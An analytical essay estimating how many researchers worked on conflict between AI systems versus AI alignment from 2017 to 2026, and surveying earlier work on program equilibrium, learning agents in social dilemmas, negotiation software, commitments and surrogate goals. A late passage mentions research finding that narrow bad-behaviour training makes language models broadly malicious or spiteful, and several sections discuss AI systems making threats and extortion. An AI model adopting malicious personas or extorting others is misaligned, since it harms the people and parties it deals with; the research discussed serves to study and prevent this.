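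A commenter asked how the foundation's research differed from that of other organizations concerned with the long-term future, and what it did that no one else did. A staff member replied that the difference was philosophical, and that in practice it meant "a particular focus on conflict involving AI systems". This implies that other groups paid less attention to conflict, but the reply was short and did not describe what any other group was doing. For background, the staff member recommended Gloor's essay, in which conflict was one danger among many, and a research agenda that the foundation had not yet published.

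The Effective Altruism Foundation's plans for 2019 still included work on alignment. It intended to study how different approaches to alignment affect the likelihood and scope of failures, and how to make those approaches more robust. It planned this alongside its research on conflict and did not suggest that one should replace the other. The foundation also said it was uncertain how many opportunities there were to support the work it wanted outside its own organization, which suggests that it had not counted the researchers in the area.

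The comparison changed in December 2019, when the preface to the new agenda named malevolence, accident and conflict as sources of s-risks. In its plans for 2020, the Center on Long-Term Risk repeated the preface's main claim, that s-risks from conflict were "among the most important, tractable, and neglected of these". With only three sources, "among the most neglected" is a fairly modest claim, since it could mean that conflict was the most neglected or only that it was about as neglected as one of the others. The preface supports the claim about importance by discussing threats, with the Cold War as an example of the danger, but it offers no evidence for the claim about neglect, such as a list of people or projects working on malevolence or accident.

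CLR also continued to make the older comparison. In the same plans for 2020, it offered donors several reasons to support it, including that work on s-risks was "particularly neglected and reasonably tractable". A donor could accept this and still prefer work on malevolence, or accept that conflict was more neglected than other sources of s-risks and still think alignment a better use of money. Together, the two claims suggest that conflict was a small part of an already small field, but they do not show how small either was.

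CLR also thought its work had received less outside engagement partly because, until 2018, people concerned mainly with s-risks had hardly collaborated with people concerned mainly with existential risks, even though their philosophical views and interest in AI overlapped. CLR had spent four years trying to close this divide, and in response to feedback it had turned from public moral advocacy towards research. If poor relations between the two groups kept some researchers away, their absence was not evidence that the problem was hopeless, and the neglect might shrink as relations improved.

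One commenter on the preface asked whether a focus on s-risks led to different technical goals. Jesse Clifton, the agenda's main author, replied that it definitely changed which topics within AI safety a researcher would put first. He mentioned near misses as a possible downside of some alignment work, and said some of his colleagues had more developed views on them, but he did not mention crowding. He also said he had tried to choose topics that people without a special concern for s-risks would find valuable. This made collaboration easier, but it also gave others a reason to do the same research, so the topics might not stay neglected.

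### Unexplored avenues in an old subject

The agenda itself, Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), made a narrower claim of neglect, about particular questions in a subject that many people already studied. Clifton acknowledged that political theorists, economists, psychologists, biologists and others had long studied cooperation. He also wrote that machine learning researchers were taking a growing interest in it, and cited several of their papers. But he said that certain "avenues for understanding cooperation failures" with existing AI tools were unexplored. These included how AI systems might cooperate better if they could inspect each other, and how different ways of training several systems together affect their behavior.

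Clifton argued that advanced AI could make existing knowledge about cooperation insufficient. AI systems might be able to make more credible commitments than people can, modify themselves, or model one another in new ways, and failed bargains between very powerful parties could do far more harm. If he was right, counting everyone who studies cooperation would greatly overstate the effort devoted to conflict between AI systems. But some of their work would still be useful, since he drew heavily on it.

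Clifton came close to comparing his subject with alignment when he described existing research on long-term AI safety. He wrote that much of it concerned systems that act like agents with their own goals, but that catastrophic failures of cooperation could also happen between people using powerful but narrow AI tools. He was contrasting the scenarios researchers studied, and he gave no numbers. He also called preventing such failures "a critical component" of the wider effort to make advanced AI safe. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a version of the agenda published as a series of posts before the change of name, also aims to avoid conflict between AI systems.

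Later in 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) seems to have felt less need to justify its priorities by calling them neglected. Its *Priority areas* page lists interactions between AI systems first, followed by AI governance, decision theory, malevolent people and research on priorities, but does not claim that any of these is neglected. CLR did write that avoiding conflict might create governance problems "beyond those commonly discussed" by researchers of AI risk, because the outcome depends on the design of every system involved. This suggests a gap in the discussion but does not show how large it was. The archived page and an earlier copy, in which CLR still presented the list as current, both include papers from 2021, so neither is an unaltered record of 2020.

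At the end of that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* described work on s-risks as "still in its infancy". The organization planned to build a field around bargaining between AI systems that learn, and conflict remained its first priority. But it had also taken up malevolence as a second focus, after publishing on it early in 2020. It did not yet know how the two compared, so conflict's rank among the sources of s-risks was still somewhat open a year after the preface. CLR used the immaturity of the field as a reason to explore entirely new areas, such as political polarization, rather than to concentrate on conflict.

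### No headcount, and no claim that alignment was crowded

None of these statements about neglect includes a count of alignment researchers or of people working on conflict between AI systems, and none describes alignment as crowded. Gloor came closest to calling it crowded in 2016, when he said that other people were already pursuing the best outcomes, so someone should attend to the worst. He was arguing for dividing up the work, but did not say how many people were doing each part. His remark also concerned fail-safe measures, many of which are themselves alignment research.

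The organizations published their own staff numbers. The Effective Altruism Foundation expected 12 full-time equivalent employees in 2019, but this included people who raised money for other charities. The Center on Long-Term Risk expected 7.4 for 2020, and at the end of that year it put its team at about 10. These figures include operations staff, and not all of the researchers worked on conflict. The figures also leave out people elsewhere who studied the same problems.

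Other figures describe the organization's contacts. In May 2019, 21 researchers in AI safety and strategy, including some from DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, attended a workshop on preventing bad outcomes from AI. CLR sent its first research newsletter to about 70 researchers and advised 13 people who were considering work on s-risks. Since attending a workshop or receiving a newsletter does not make someone a dedicated researcher, these figures are better evidence of how many people were willing to hear about s-risks than of how many worked on them.

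The Center on Long-Term Risk's (CLR) attempts to fund research are better evidence of a gap. In 2020 CLR concluded that it had to do more of its own work on bargaining between AI systems before it could make many more grants in that area. It planned to produce technical research that would show potential grantees what kind of work it wanted. It had also found general application rounds not very valuable. CLR had probably not found many people already doing the kind of work it wanted. But researchers elsewhere may have been studying cooperation between AI systems without sharing CLR's particular interests or knowing about its fund.

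## How many researchers worked on each problem

In 2020 about 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, and perhaps five worked on conflict between AI systems for the same reasons as CLR. But if everyone who studied cooperation between AI systems counts, whatever their reasons, the two groups may have been about the same size. The figures for alignment come from published estimates. Nobody seems to have published a figure for conflict, so the numbers for it here are reconstructed from staff pages and plans, or in some cases guessed.

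### Who counts as a dedicated researcher

Under a strict definition, a dedicated researcher mainly studies conflict between AI systems and does so mainly to prevent it. A topic definition includes anyone who mainly studies such conflict, whatever their motive. A loose definition includes anyone who has produced something relevant to the problem, such as a paper or an algorithm, even if most of their work is about something else.

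The topic definition best measures how much research is being done, because a proof about bargaining is equally useful whatever the motive behind it. The strict definition is better for guessing which questions will still be open in a few years, because someone who studies cooperation to make agents better at games has no particular reason to work on threats to cause suffering. The loose definition mostly shows how many people could help if they wanted to.

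| | Strict | Topic | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theorist at MIRI | No | Usually no | Yes |
| Laboratory researcher training agents on social dilemmas | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Doctoral student on an EAF grant | Depends on the thesis | Depends on the thesis | Usually yes |
| Fundraiser at EAF | No | No | No |

A decision theorist at MIRI studies how an agent should choose, including when other agents can predict its choice. This bears on threats and commitments, but the main topic is rational choice in general. Counting decision theorists as conflict researchers would change both sides of the comparison, because counts of alignment researchers normally include MIRI's staff. If 50 people worked on alignment and five on conflict, moving five decision theorists from the first group to the second would change the ratio from 10:1 to 4.5:1. The Effective Altruism Foundation might well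 have counted them as conflict researchers, since it treated "AI-related decision theory and bargaining" as a single research area in its plans for 2019.

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates. A laboratory researcher who trains AI agents to play such games is studying a small-scale version of conflict between AI systems. They may want to build more capable agents, or to understand how cooperation arises in people and animals, without thinking about catastrophic conflict. Someone who thinks we can learn nothing about powerful AI systems from small games would also exclude this researcher under the topic definition.

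An EAF grant does little to show whether a doctoral student should be counted, because the fund supported students, academics and independent researchers working on alignment, fail-safe designs and AI governance as well as bargaining. A student meets the strict definition if their thesis is about how AI systems could avoid destructive bargaining and they are writing it to help prevent such bargaining. A student who spends three months on the subject counts as a quarter of a full-time equivalent for that year. EAF hired Clifton part-time in 2019 while he was working on a doctorate in statistics, so he counts as one dedicated researcher but less than one full-time equivalent.

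The fundraiser may care more about preventing suffering than anyone else in the table, but does no research. Some of EAF's fundraising also paid for work on AI alignment, the other problem in the comparison. The Effective Altruism Foundation (2017) reported that much of the money it had raised through two online poker companies went to AI safety work at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute.

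Workshop guests and newsletter readers don't count either. Including the 21 guests and roughly 70 readers would make the group of five dedicated researchers about 19 times as large, and some of the guests were probably already in the counts for alignment.

### Counts of alignment researchers

80,000 Hours' *The case for reducing existential risks*, which seems to date from about 2017 with later additions, gives the lowest published figure. It mentions *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on preventing accidents with machine learning systems, and says that "only about 20 people work full-time on similar research". The figure covers one style of research and may leave out more theoretical work, such as MIRI's.

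*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) lists most of the other figures from the period. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote in 2022 that there were about ten AI safety groups with about ten researchers each, and that the total had grown from about 30 in 2017. The news site Vox reported about 50 people working full-time on technical AI safety in 2020.

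| Year | Researchers | Whom the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| About 2017 | about 20 | Full-time, on research like *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (80,000 Hours) |
| 2017 | about 30 | AI safety researchers, as Todd put it in 2022 |
| 2020 | about 50 | Full-time, technical AI safety (Vox) |
| 2021 | under 100 | Full-time, technical alignment (a presentation) |
| 2022 | about 100 | Todd's ten groups of ten |
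| 2022 | about 300 | Full-time equivalents, technical AI safety (*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*) |

The figure of 300 is the only one in the table with a detailed published method. The author listed organizations and estimated how many people at each worked full-time on AI safety, using staff pages where possible and otherwise asking people who worked there or checking publications and LinkedIn. Another 80 or so were independent researchers, academics elsewhere and people in training programs. The author found them by looking up everyone who had posted in the previous six months on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

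One reader of the first version pointed out that several of the forum's leading writers also worked at listed organizations and had been counted twice, so the author looked up each writer individually. The author also doubled the estimates for DeepMind and OpenAI, from five researchers to ten each. Another reader argued that the separate figure for non-technical researchers, then 93, should be about 55. The author accepted some of these cuts but kept a rounded total of 100. Since a careful count in 2022 could be this far off for the staff of a policy institute, the difference between 20 and 30 in 2017 is too small to mean much.

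The figures for 2020 and 2022 are hard to reconcile. If Vox's 50 and the later 300 measured the same thing, the field grew sixfold in two years, or by about 145 per cent a year. The 2022 count's author estimated that the number of technical researchers had grown by 28 per cent a year since 2000. At that rate, a field of 300 in 2022 would have had about 180 people in 2020, more than three times Vox's figure, and 87 in 2017, nearly three times Todd's.

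Most of the gap probably comes from whom people counted. Someone asking around in 2020 would have found the staff of a few well-known groups, but would have been less likely to find an independent researcher or a doctoral student in an unrelated department. The backward calculation assumes that every organization grew steadily from nothing to its size in 2022. It also misses anyone whose group had closed by then, because it uses a list of organizations that still existed that year. Even so, 50 seems like a narrow count for 2020 and 180 a generous one.

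An update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), is less useful for the early years. It lists each organization at its present size for every year since its founding, so Google DeepMind is listed with 30 safety researchers in 2010. The resulting total for 2015 is about 50 technical researchers. A commenter who remembered the field then guessed "at most 30", and the author agreed that 50 was too high. Another commenter noticed that the 2016 figure had risen from under 50 in the old version to over 100 in the new one.

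All these counts depend on researchers' motives. The 2022 count defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which excludes most research on self-driving cars or biased software. The counts are therefore best compared with the number of conflict researchers under the strict definition. Some of the people counted may have worked on conflict, but too few to change the totals much.

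### Conflict researchers at FRI, EAF and CLR

The organizations' total staff is a poor guide to how many people did research. For 2018, the Effective Altruism Foundation expected to have between 11 and 16 full-time equivalents across three projects, with three to four in fundraising, three to four in community building in German-speaking countries, and five to nine at FRI. Making donations tax-deductible in five countries took about one full-time post, which may be more staff time than FRI gave to conflict that year.

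FRI's five to nine posts covered advocacy as well as research, and the research was spread over six areas. Two were about ethics, including a study of what people believe about population ethics. The others were research on priorities, decision theory, cooperation with agents elsewhere in a possible multiverse, and worst-case AI safety. Conflict appeared explicitly in one of the two questions on worst-case AI safety, which was how to reduce the risk of superintelligent AI systems causing suffering "in conflict situations". If FRI had divided its time equally between the six areas, and between those two questions, conflict would have received a twelfth of it, or 0.4 to 0.75 of a full-time post. If all the work on decision theory, multiverse cooperation and worst-case AI safety counts, the share rises to half, or 2.5 to 4.5 posts.

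The range for FRI's size was wide because FRI expected some researchers to leave during 2018 and continue their work at universities, while others might join. Those who left would no longer count toward FRI's size but might still work on the topic.

EAF expected to have 12 full-time equivalents in 2019, again including fundraisers, as well as people who were finishing a campaign over the city of Zurich's aid budget or handing over community building to others. FRI accounted for about half of EAF's staff in the plan for 2018, and the same share of 12 is about six. EAF later reported that its research in 2019 was mainly about conflict involving advanced AI systems, but the research staff also ran workshops, gave career advice and made grants. If they spent half to three quarters of their time on conflict research, that makes three to five full-time equivalents. The lower end seems more likely,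 because Clifton was part-time and EAF said its research team lacked a leader with academic experience.

The Center on Long-Term Risk had about 10 full-time equivalents by the end of 2020, more than the 7.4 it had expected for the year. Torges (2020) reported in *Center on long-term risk* that the organization had hired six people for its research team that year. Anyone who joined in the autumn added only a few months of research, so the year-end figure is too high for the year as a whole.

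No staff list from 2020 shows who worked on what, but a Center on Long-Term Risk team page from about 2023 does. Of the 12 people listed, only six belonged to the "causes of conflict" research group, including Clifton, who was by then executive director. Three other researchers worked on other subjects or on several at once, and the remaining three people ran operations and community building.

Applying these shares to 2020 gives a low figure of 3.7 people (half of 7.4) and a high figure of 7.5 (three quarters of 10). The high figure is right only if everyone in research worked on conflict, which is surely not the case, since CLR also took up malevolence that year. The same method gives about seven people for late 2021, when the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* (2021) put the team at about 14.

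CLR also had ten summer research fellows in 2020, according to its *Team* page. If each stayed for ten weeks, together they were equivalent to about two full-time researchers for the year, and not all of them studied conflict. They mattered more for later years, because five of the nine researchers listed on the page from about 2023 had first come as summer fellows.

A few people elsewhere also met the strict definition. Caspar Oesterheld was a researcher at FRI from 2016 to 2018, then became a doctoral student working on how AI systems can cooperate and avoid conflict. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2019, with a grant from the EAF's fund, about the pressure to make commitments before other agents do. He later became CLR's lead researcher. There may have been one or two others, so a reasonable total for 2020 is four to ten people, most likely about five.

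| Year | Total staff | Conflict researchers, strict definition (reconstructed) |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 11–16 at EAF, of whom 5–9 at FRI | 0.4–4.5 |
| 2019 | 12 at EAF | 3–5 |
| 2020 | 7.4 expected at CLR, about 10 by December | 4–10, including a few elsewhere |

In a group this small, the number of people is a poor measure of how much work gets done. One commenter on the 2022 count mentioned Price's law, a rule of thumb that half of the work in a field is done by the square root of the number of people in it. By that rule, 20 of 400 AI safety researchers would do half of the work in their field, and about two of five conflict researchers would do half in theirs. Whether Clifton worked half-time or full-time may therefore have mattered more than whether CLR had one junior researcher more or less.

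### Researchers with other motives

The topic definition includes everyone who mainly studied conflict or cooperation between AI systems, for any reason, such as the machine learning researchers Clifton cited. Any figure here is a guess. If there were three to eight teams worldwide, with three to five people each, that makes about 10 to 40 researchers. Adding the people who meet the strict definition gives a total of 14 to 50 for 2020. Counting authors would give a higher number, because many people who co-write papers on social dilemmas spend most of their time on something else.

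The loose definition, which counts anyone who had produced something relevant, has no natural limit. If three or four times as many people met it as had made conflict between AI systems their main topic, the total would be about 40 to 200, counting only people who work on AI. Including every economist and political scientist with a useful result on bargaining or the causes of war would raise the total to thousands, and by that standard conflict was never neglected. But the same standard would also add every computer scientist with a result that helps alignment to the alignment count.

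### The ratio and what moves it

| Definition | Alignment researchers, 2020 | Conflict researchers, 2020 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50–180 | 4–10 | 5:1 to 45:1 |
| Topic | 50–180 | 14–50 | 1:1 to 13:1 |
| Loose | about 450 | 40–200 | 2:1 to 11:1 |

Only the strict row applies the same criteria to both problems. The topic row counts conflict researchers regardless of motive but still applies the test of motive to alignment researchers, because every published count of them does. Many people work on making AI systems do what their users want for purely commercial reasons, and including them would raise the ratio, perhaps by a lot. For the loose row, the nearest available figure for alignment is from 2021, when about 450 of roughly 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists were working on AI safety, according to *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*.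 That figure includes people who did no research and excludes everyone outside the movement.

For 2017 and 2018, the strict ratio could have been anywhere from about 4:1 to 75:1. The lower figure is 20 alignment researchers divided by 4.5 at FRI, and the higher one is 30 divided by 0.4. This range is so wide that it is nearly useless, and almost all of the width comes from uncertainty about the FRI figure. When a group has fewer than five members, reclassifying one person can double or halve the ratio.

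The following table starts from 50 alignment researchers and five conflict researchers in 2020, and changes one choice at a time.

| Choice | Alignment | Conflict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50 | 5 | 10:1 |
| Lowest estimate for conflict | 50 | 4 | 12.5:1 |
| All ten of CLR's staff count as conflict researchers | 50 | 10 | 5:1 |
| Five decision theorists count under conflict | 45 | 10 | 4.5:1 |
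| Alignment figure from the 2022 count, run backwards | 180 | 5 | 36:1 |
| 25 people with other motives count under conflict | 50 | 30 | 1.7:1 |

Dropping the test of motive for conflict lowers the ratio about sixfold, the largest change. Switching between the narrow and the generous count of alignment researchers changes it by a factor of 3.6. Mistaking CLR's whole staff for researchers, the easiest error to make with the published figures, only halves it.

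The claim that almost no dedicated researchers worked on conflict between AI systems was therefore true under the strict definition. The world may have had less than one full-time post in 2018 and probably had no more than ten in 2020. The claim is too strong under the topic definition, which probably covered at least a dozen people and perhaps as many as 50, and it is false under the loose definition.

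There is a fairly good case that alignment was neglected in those years too. The field had only twenty or thirty people in 2017, and Todd was still arguing in 2022 that AI safety was not saturated. He compared its 100 researchers with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. The person who made the 2022 count thought the second figure was far too high, because it includes people who don't advance the state of the art, but agreed that almost certainly fewer people worked on safety than on capabilities.

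### The two groups in 2025 and 2026

The newest full count of AI safety researchers seems to be *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, which estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. It uses much the same method as the 2022 count, drawing on staff pages, LinkedIn and published research and then making what the author called an "intuitive guess". The total is probably too low. One commenter thought that Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 counted. Another observed that each revision had raised the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current one might be 50 to 100 per cent too low. In March 2026, Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which suggests a few hundred.

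The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has hardly grown in the same period, and fewer of its researchers now work on conflict. In November 2026 its staff page listed six researchers, four research affiliates and three people in management, community work and operations. Two of the researchers, Anthony DiGiovanni and Paul Knott, do conceptual work. DiGiovanni leads research on safe Pareto improvements, changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as before. Knott has broader interests, including how soon the risks from AI might arrive.

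The four empirical researchers mostly study how language models behave and what they learn from training. One works on detecting and reducing misalignment, and another lists the alignment of language models among his interests. The biography of a third, Maxime Riché, still mentions technical support for research on cooperation between AI systems, but the wording is unchanged since about 2023 and may be out of date. Among the affiliates, James Faville works on conflict between AI systems. So between one and three people on the page meet the strict definition, compared with six in about 2023.

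Departures explain part of the decline. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January 2025, and Mia Taylor, another member of the old conflict group, left in August. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also chose a new subject. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) described its empirical research as a study of the "personas" that language models adopt. CLR had helped with the paper that first found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior can make it malicious much more generally. It called malicious personas "an alignment failure that is especially concerning from an s-risk perspective".

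The same review still describes CLR's research as primarily about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation between powerful AI systems. The staff list fits this description only if research on personas counts as research on conflict. There is some case for counting it, because the empirical team has also investigated whether models become spiteful after training on zero-sum games, and a spiteful AI system would be more likely to start a conflict. If all four empirical researchers count, CLR has five or six people working on conflict, about as many as before. The four would also count as alignment researchers.

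Other groups have taken up related work. The 2025 estimate includes two that the author classified under "multi-agent alignment". Vincent Conitzer's research group has eight full-time equivalents, and a company called Softmax has three. Oesterheld is now assistant director of a Carnegie Mellon University laboratory that studies the foundations of cooperation between AI systems. If everyone in the two multi-agent groups and three people at CLR meet the strict definition, there are 600 technical AI safety researchers to 14 conflict researchers, or about 43:1. If only DiGiovanni and Oesterheld meet it, the ratio is 300:1.

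Both ratios are well above the 10:1 starting point for 2020, but the 2025 estimate covers far more organizations than Vox could have had in mind. The generous count of alignment researchers for 2020 gives 36:1, close to the lower of the two ratios. Conflict may therefore be only slightly more neglected relative to alignment than it was in 2020, or several times more. There is no new ratio for the topic definition, because nobody seems to have counted the researchers who now study cooperation and competition between AI agents for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

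## What research on bargaining between AI systems already existed

By 2020, game theorists had known for more than thirty years how programs that read each other's code could cooperate. AI laboratories were training agents on social dilemmas, and there was an international competition for negotiation software. Given this work in other fields, the claim that bargaining between AI systems was neglected is largely wrong about cooperation in simple games. The claim is much stronger for threats and for parties that commit to incompatible ideas of a fair deal.

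### Programs that read each other's code

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses payoffs in which a player who defects gains 1 unit and the other player loses 2.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
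|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 2 each | Player 1 gets 0, player 2 gets 3 |
| **Player 1 defects** | Player 1 gets 3, player 2 gets 0 | 1 each |

If the players meet only once and cannot see each other's plans, standard game theory predicts that both will defect and get 1.

Cooperation becomes possible if each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. In the 1980s McAfee and Howard each described a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else gets at most 1, because the opponent's program then defects. So neither player gains by switching. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced the result in 2004 and called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

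This kind of cooperation breaks easily. If one player adds a comment to its code, which doesn't change what the program does, the two programs no longer match and both defect. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will.

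1. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second one does.
2. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A, so a proof of A would make B true. In the same way, a proof of B would make A true.
3. A proof of "A and B" would give a proof of each part, and would therefore make both parts true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, covers exactly this case. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement.
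5. So "A and B" has a proof. Both programs find it, and both cooperate.

The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. No program can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it (assuming that ordinary arithmetic does not prove falsehoods). Its main fault is that it also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues built a second program, PrudentBot, that cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against the program that always cooperates, and so gets the 3. They proved these results for programs with unlimited time to search for proofs, and Critch worked out a version for programs with limits on that search.

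There was already a good solution to the prisoner's dilemma for transparent programs six years before CLR's agenda, but that game has only one cooperative outcome. When two parties divide a resource, many splits are better for both than a fight, and each party prefers a different one. If one program searches for a proof that the other will accept 60:40, while the other searches for a proof that the first will accept 50:50, neither will find one.

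### Learning agents in social dilemmas

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect more reward. At DeepMind, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues used it to study when agents would learn to fight, in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In their game Gathering, two agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. Either agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits bring no reward, but while the other agent is gone, the agent that fired has all the apples to itself.

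The researchers varied how fast the apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed away, and trained the agents for 40 million steps. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or removals longer. Conflict thus emerged from competition alone, though the experiment was meant to describe how conflict arises, not to prevent it.

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tried to prevent mutual defection in a prisoner's dilemma that the same two agents play repeatedly. An ordinary learner treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings. Two such learners usually end up defecting every time, which gives each an average reward of about −2 in this version of the game.

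The new method, LOLA, changes what the agent tries to maximize. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters that determine how the two agents behave. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to increase its expected reward, V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner adjusts θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the other agent's next learning update. Since Δθ₂ depends partly on θ₁, the learner takes account of how its own behavior will affect what the other agent learns. Two LOLA agents learned to play tit-for-tat, in which each agent does what the other did in the previous round, and so they cooperated out of self-interest.

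Foerster and colleagues also had a motive similar to CLR's. They expected learning agents to take part in human society, and wrote that failing to develop methods that lead to reciprocity "would lead to disastrous outcomes". A headcount that excludes laboratory researchers because of their motives may therefore miss some people who shared part of CLR's concern.

LOLA had limits that mattered for powerful systems. *COLA* (2022) explains that a LOLA agent assumes the other agent is an ordinary learner, so two LOLA agents are each wrong about the other, and that the method can push them away from a stable outcome they have already reached. The basic version also needs access to the other agent's parameters, although another version by Foerster and colleagues estimates them from behavior.

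*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) identified only one published study that combined learning with program equilibrium, Hutter's *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020). In Hutter's study, agents in a prisoner's dilemma always ended up defecting if they made almost no allowance for each other's learning. They almost always cooperated if each assumed that the other learned about three times as fast as it really did.

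### Software that negotiates

The International Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has run since 2010. As *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) describes the format, the programs have several issues to settle before a deadline. In a sale, these might be the price and the delivery date. Each program has its own fixed scores for the possible agreements and cannot see the other programs' scores. Every program plays every other, and for years the organizers ranked them by average score.

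One problem from the 2014 competition, which *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) used as a test, has ten issues with ten possible values each, which makes ten billion possible deals. Most entrants, including the winners, have nevertheless relied on hand-written rules, according to *A Contextual Combinatorial Bandit Approach to Negotiation* (2024). That paper also compared two algorithms on 50 of the competition's problems, with at most 50 rounds of bargaining for each, and neither algorithm reached a deal in six of the problems.

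A missed deal that both sides would have preferred is a bargaining failure, so this field had been working on CLR's central problem for a decade. But the failures it studied were mild. In the 2019 test, a program that failed to agree got 0, the lowest possible score. Under the test's format, a program cannot do anything worse to its opponent than refuse a deal, and it cannot prove before the talks that it will never lower its demand. The conflicts in CLR's agenda are so dangerous because the AI systems in them can do both.

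### Decision theory at MIRI

Gloor had already credited MIRI with promising work on bargaining and decision theory. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-wrote the FairBot paper, which was inspired by new ideas in decision theory.

Clifton illustrated these ideas with an example from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must reply C or D without talking to each other. Anyone who replies D gets $5, while a reply of C earns each of the other 19 people $2. Nobody's reply can affect anyone else's, so each person always gets $5 more by replying D. But if all 20 people reason this way, they get $5 each, whereas they would get $38 each if they all replied C.

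Causal decision theory, which considers only what a choice causes, recommends D. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of every copy of its reasoning. If the 20 people reason alike, this theory recommends C. FairBot reaches a similar result by proof, without needing the other program to be a copy.

Researchers at MIRI, one of the best-known alignment groups, had also worked on threats, which are part of the problem. Clifton cites a 2015 paper by Soares and Benja Fallenstein with examples of artificial agents whose decision theories leave them open to blackmail. But a theory of how one agent should respond to blackmail does not settle what happens when the blackmailer has an equally firm policy.

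### Commitments that others can check

Credible commitment was the first large research gap that Clifton's agenda identified. Economists and political scientists had studied it in people and states for decades. In their standard analysis of a one-off threat, the target refuses to give in because carrying out the threat would harm the threatener and gain it nothing. The analysis no longer applies if the threatener has already made itself unable to back down. People can rarely do this convincingly. An AI system might do it by changing its own code or building a successor, and then letting the other side inspect the result.

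Clifton did not know whether such inspection would make conflict more or less likely. A country that watches its rival closely may discover a doomsday device before it is finished, and so avoid making its own commitment at the same time. But a commitment is useful only if others can see it, so better inspection also gives each side more reason to make one. He added that reading a robot's code does not prove that it will press the button as the code instructs. LOLA and similar methods assumed that agents could check each other's workings but did not specify how.

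Clifton also wanted to know how AI systems could settle disputes that people settle by war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two countries claim a territory worth 100 that they cannot divide. Country A has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each country would lose 20 by fighting. Fighting is worth 60 − 20 = 40 to A and 40 − 20 = 20 to B. If both trust a simulator, they can instead simulate the war once and give the territory to the winner. That is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so both are better off.

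The scheme depends on both countries accepting the 60 per cent. The political scientists Fey and Ramsay showed in 2011 that when each side has private information about its strength, a peaceful settlement may exist only if war is costly enough. Their model also assumes that the two sides start from the same probabilities. Clifton asked how parties could agree on those probabilities without bargaining over them too.

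### Threats and surrogate goals

Research on extortion also existed, from Cold War studies of blackmail to the economics of hostage-taking. Clifton proposed learning from both. He also described surrogate goals, which depended on AI systems being able to change their own goals. An agent with a surrogate goal responds to threats against a harmless substitute just as it would to threats against what it really cares about.

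Suppose an AI system wants to prevent suffering, and an extortionist can commit to creating suffering beings unless the system hands over some resources. Before any threat arrives, the system adopts a second goal that matters to nobody, such as keeping a certain moon unpainted. It responds to a threat to paint the moon exactly as it would to a threat to create suffering, giving in equally often. Painting the moon takes slightly fewer resources, so the extortionist threatens that instead. If the system refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the moon gets painted and no suffering beings are created.

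Clifton illustrated the idea with these payoffs.

| | Target gives in | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat against the real goal** | Target −5, threatener 5 | Target −10, threatener −2 |
| **Threat against the substitute** | Target −5, threatener 5 | Target 0, threatener −1.9 |

If the target refuses one time in five, it loses 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6 on average from a threat against its real goal and 4 from a threat against the substitute. The threatener gains 3.60 from the first kind of threat and 3.62 from the second, so it has a small reason to choose the substitute. It still gains from extortion, but no one suffers when a threat against the substitute fails.

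The substitute goal works only if the threatener believes that the target will act on it, and AI systems made by machine learning are unlikely to have goals that an outsider can easily identify. If the target starts to refuse more often because refusing has become harmless, the threatener will go back to threatening the real goal. Clifton also worried that an agent might adopt a second substitute to protect the first, then a third, and give up more resources each time.

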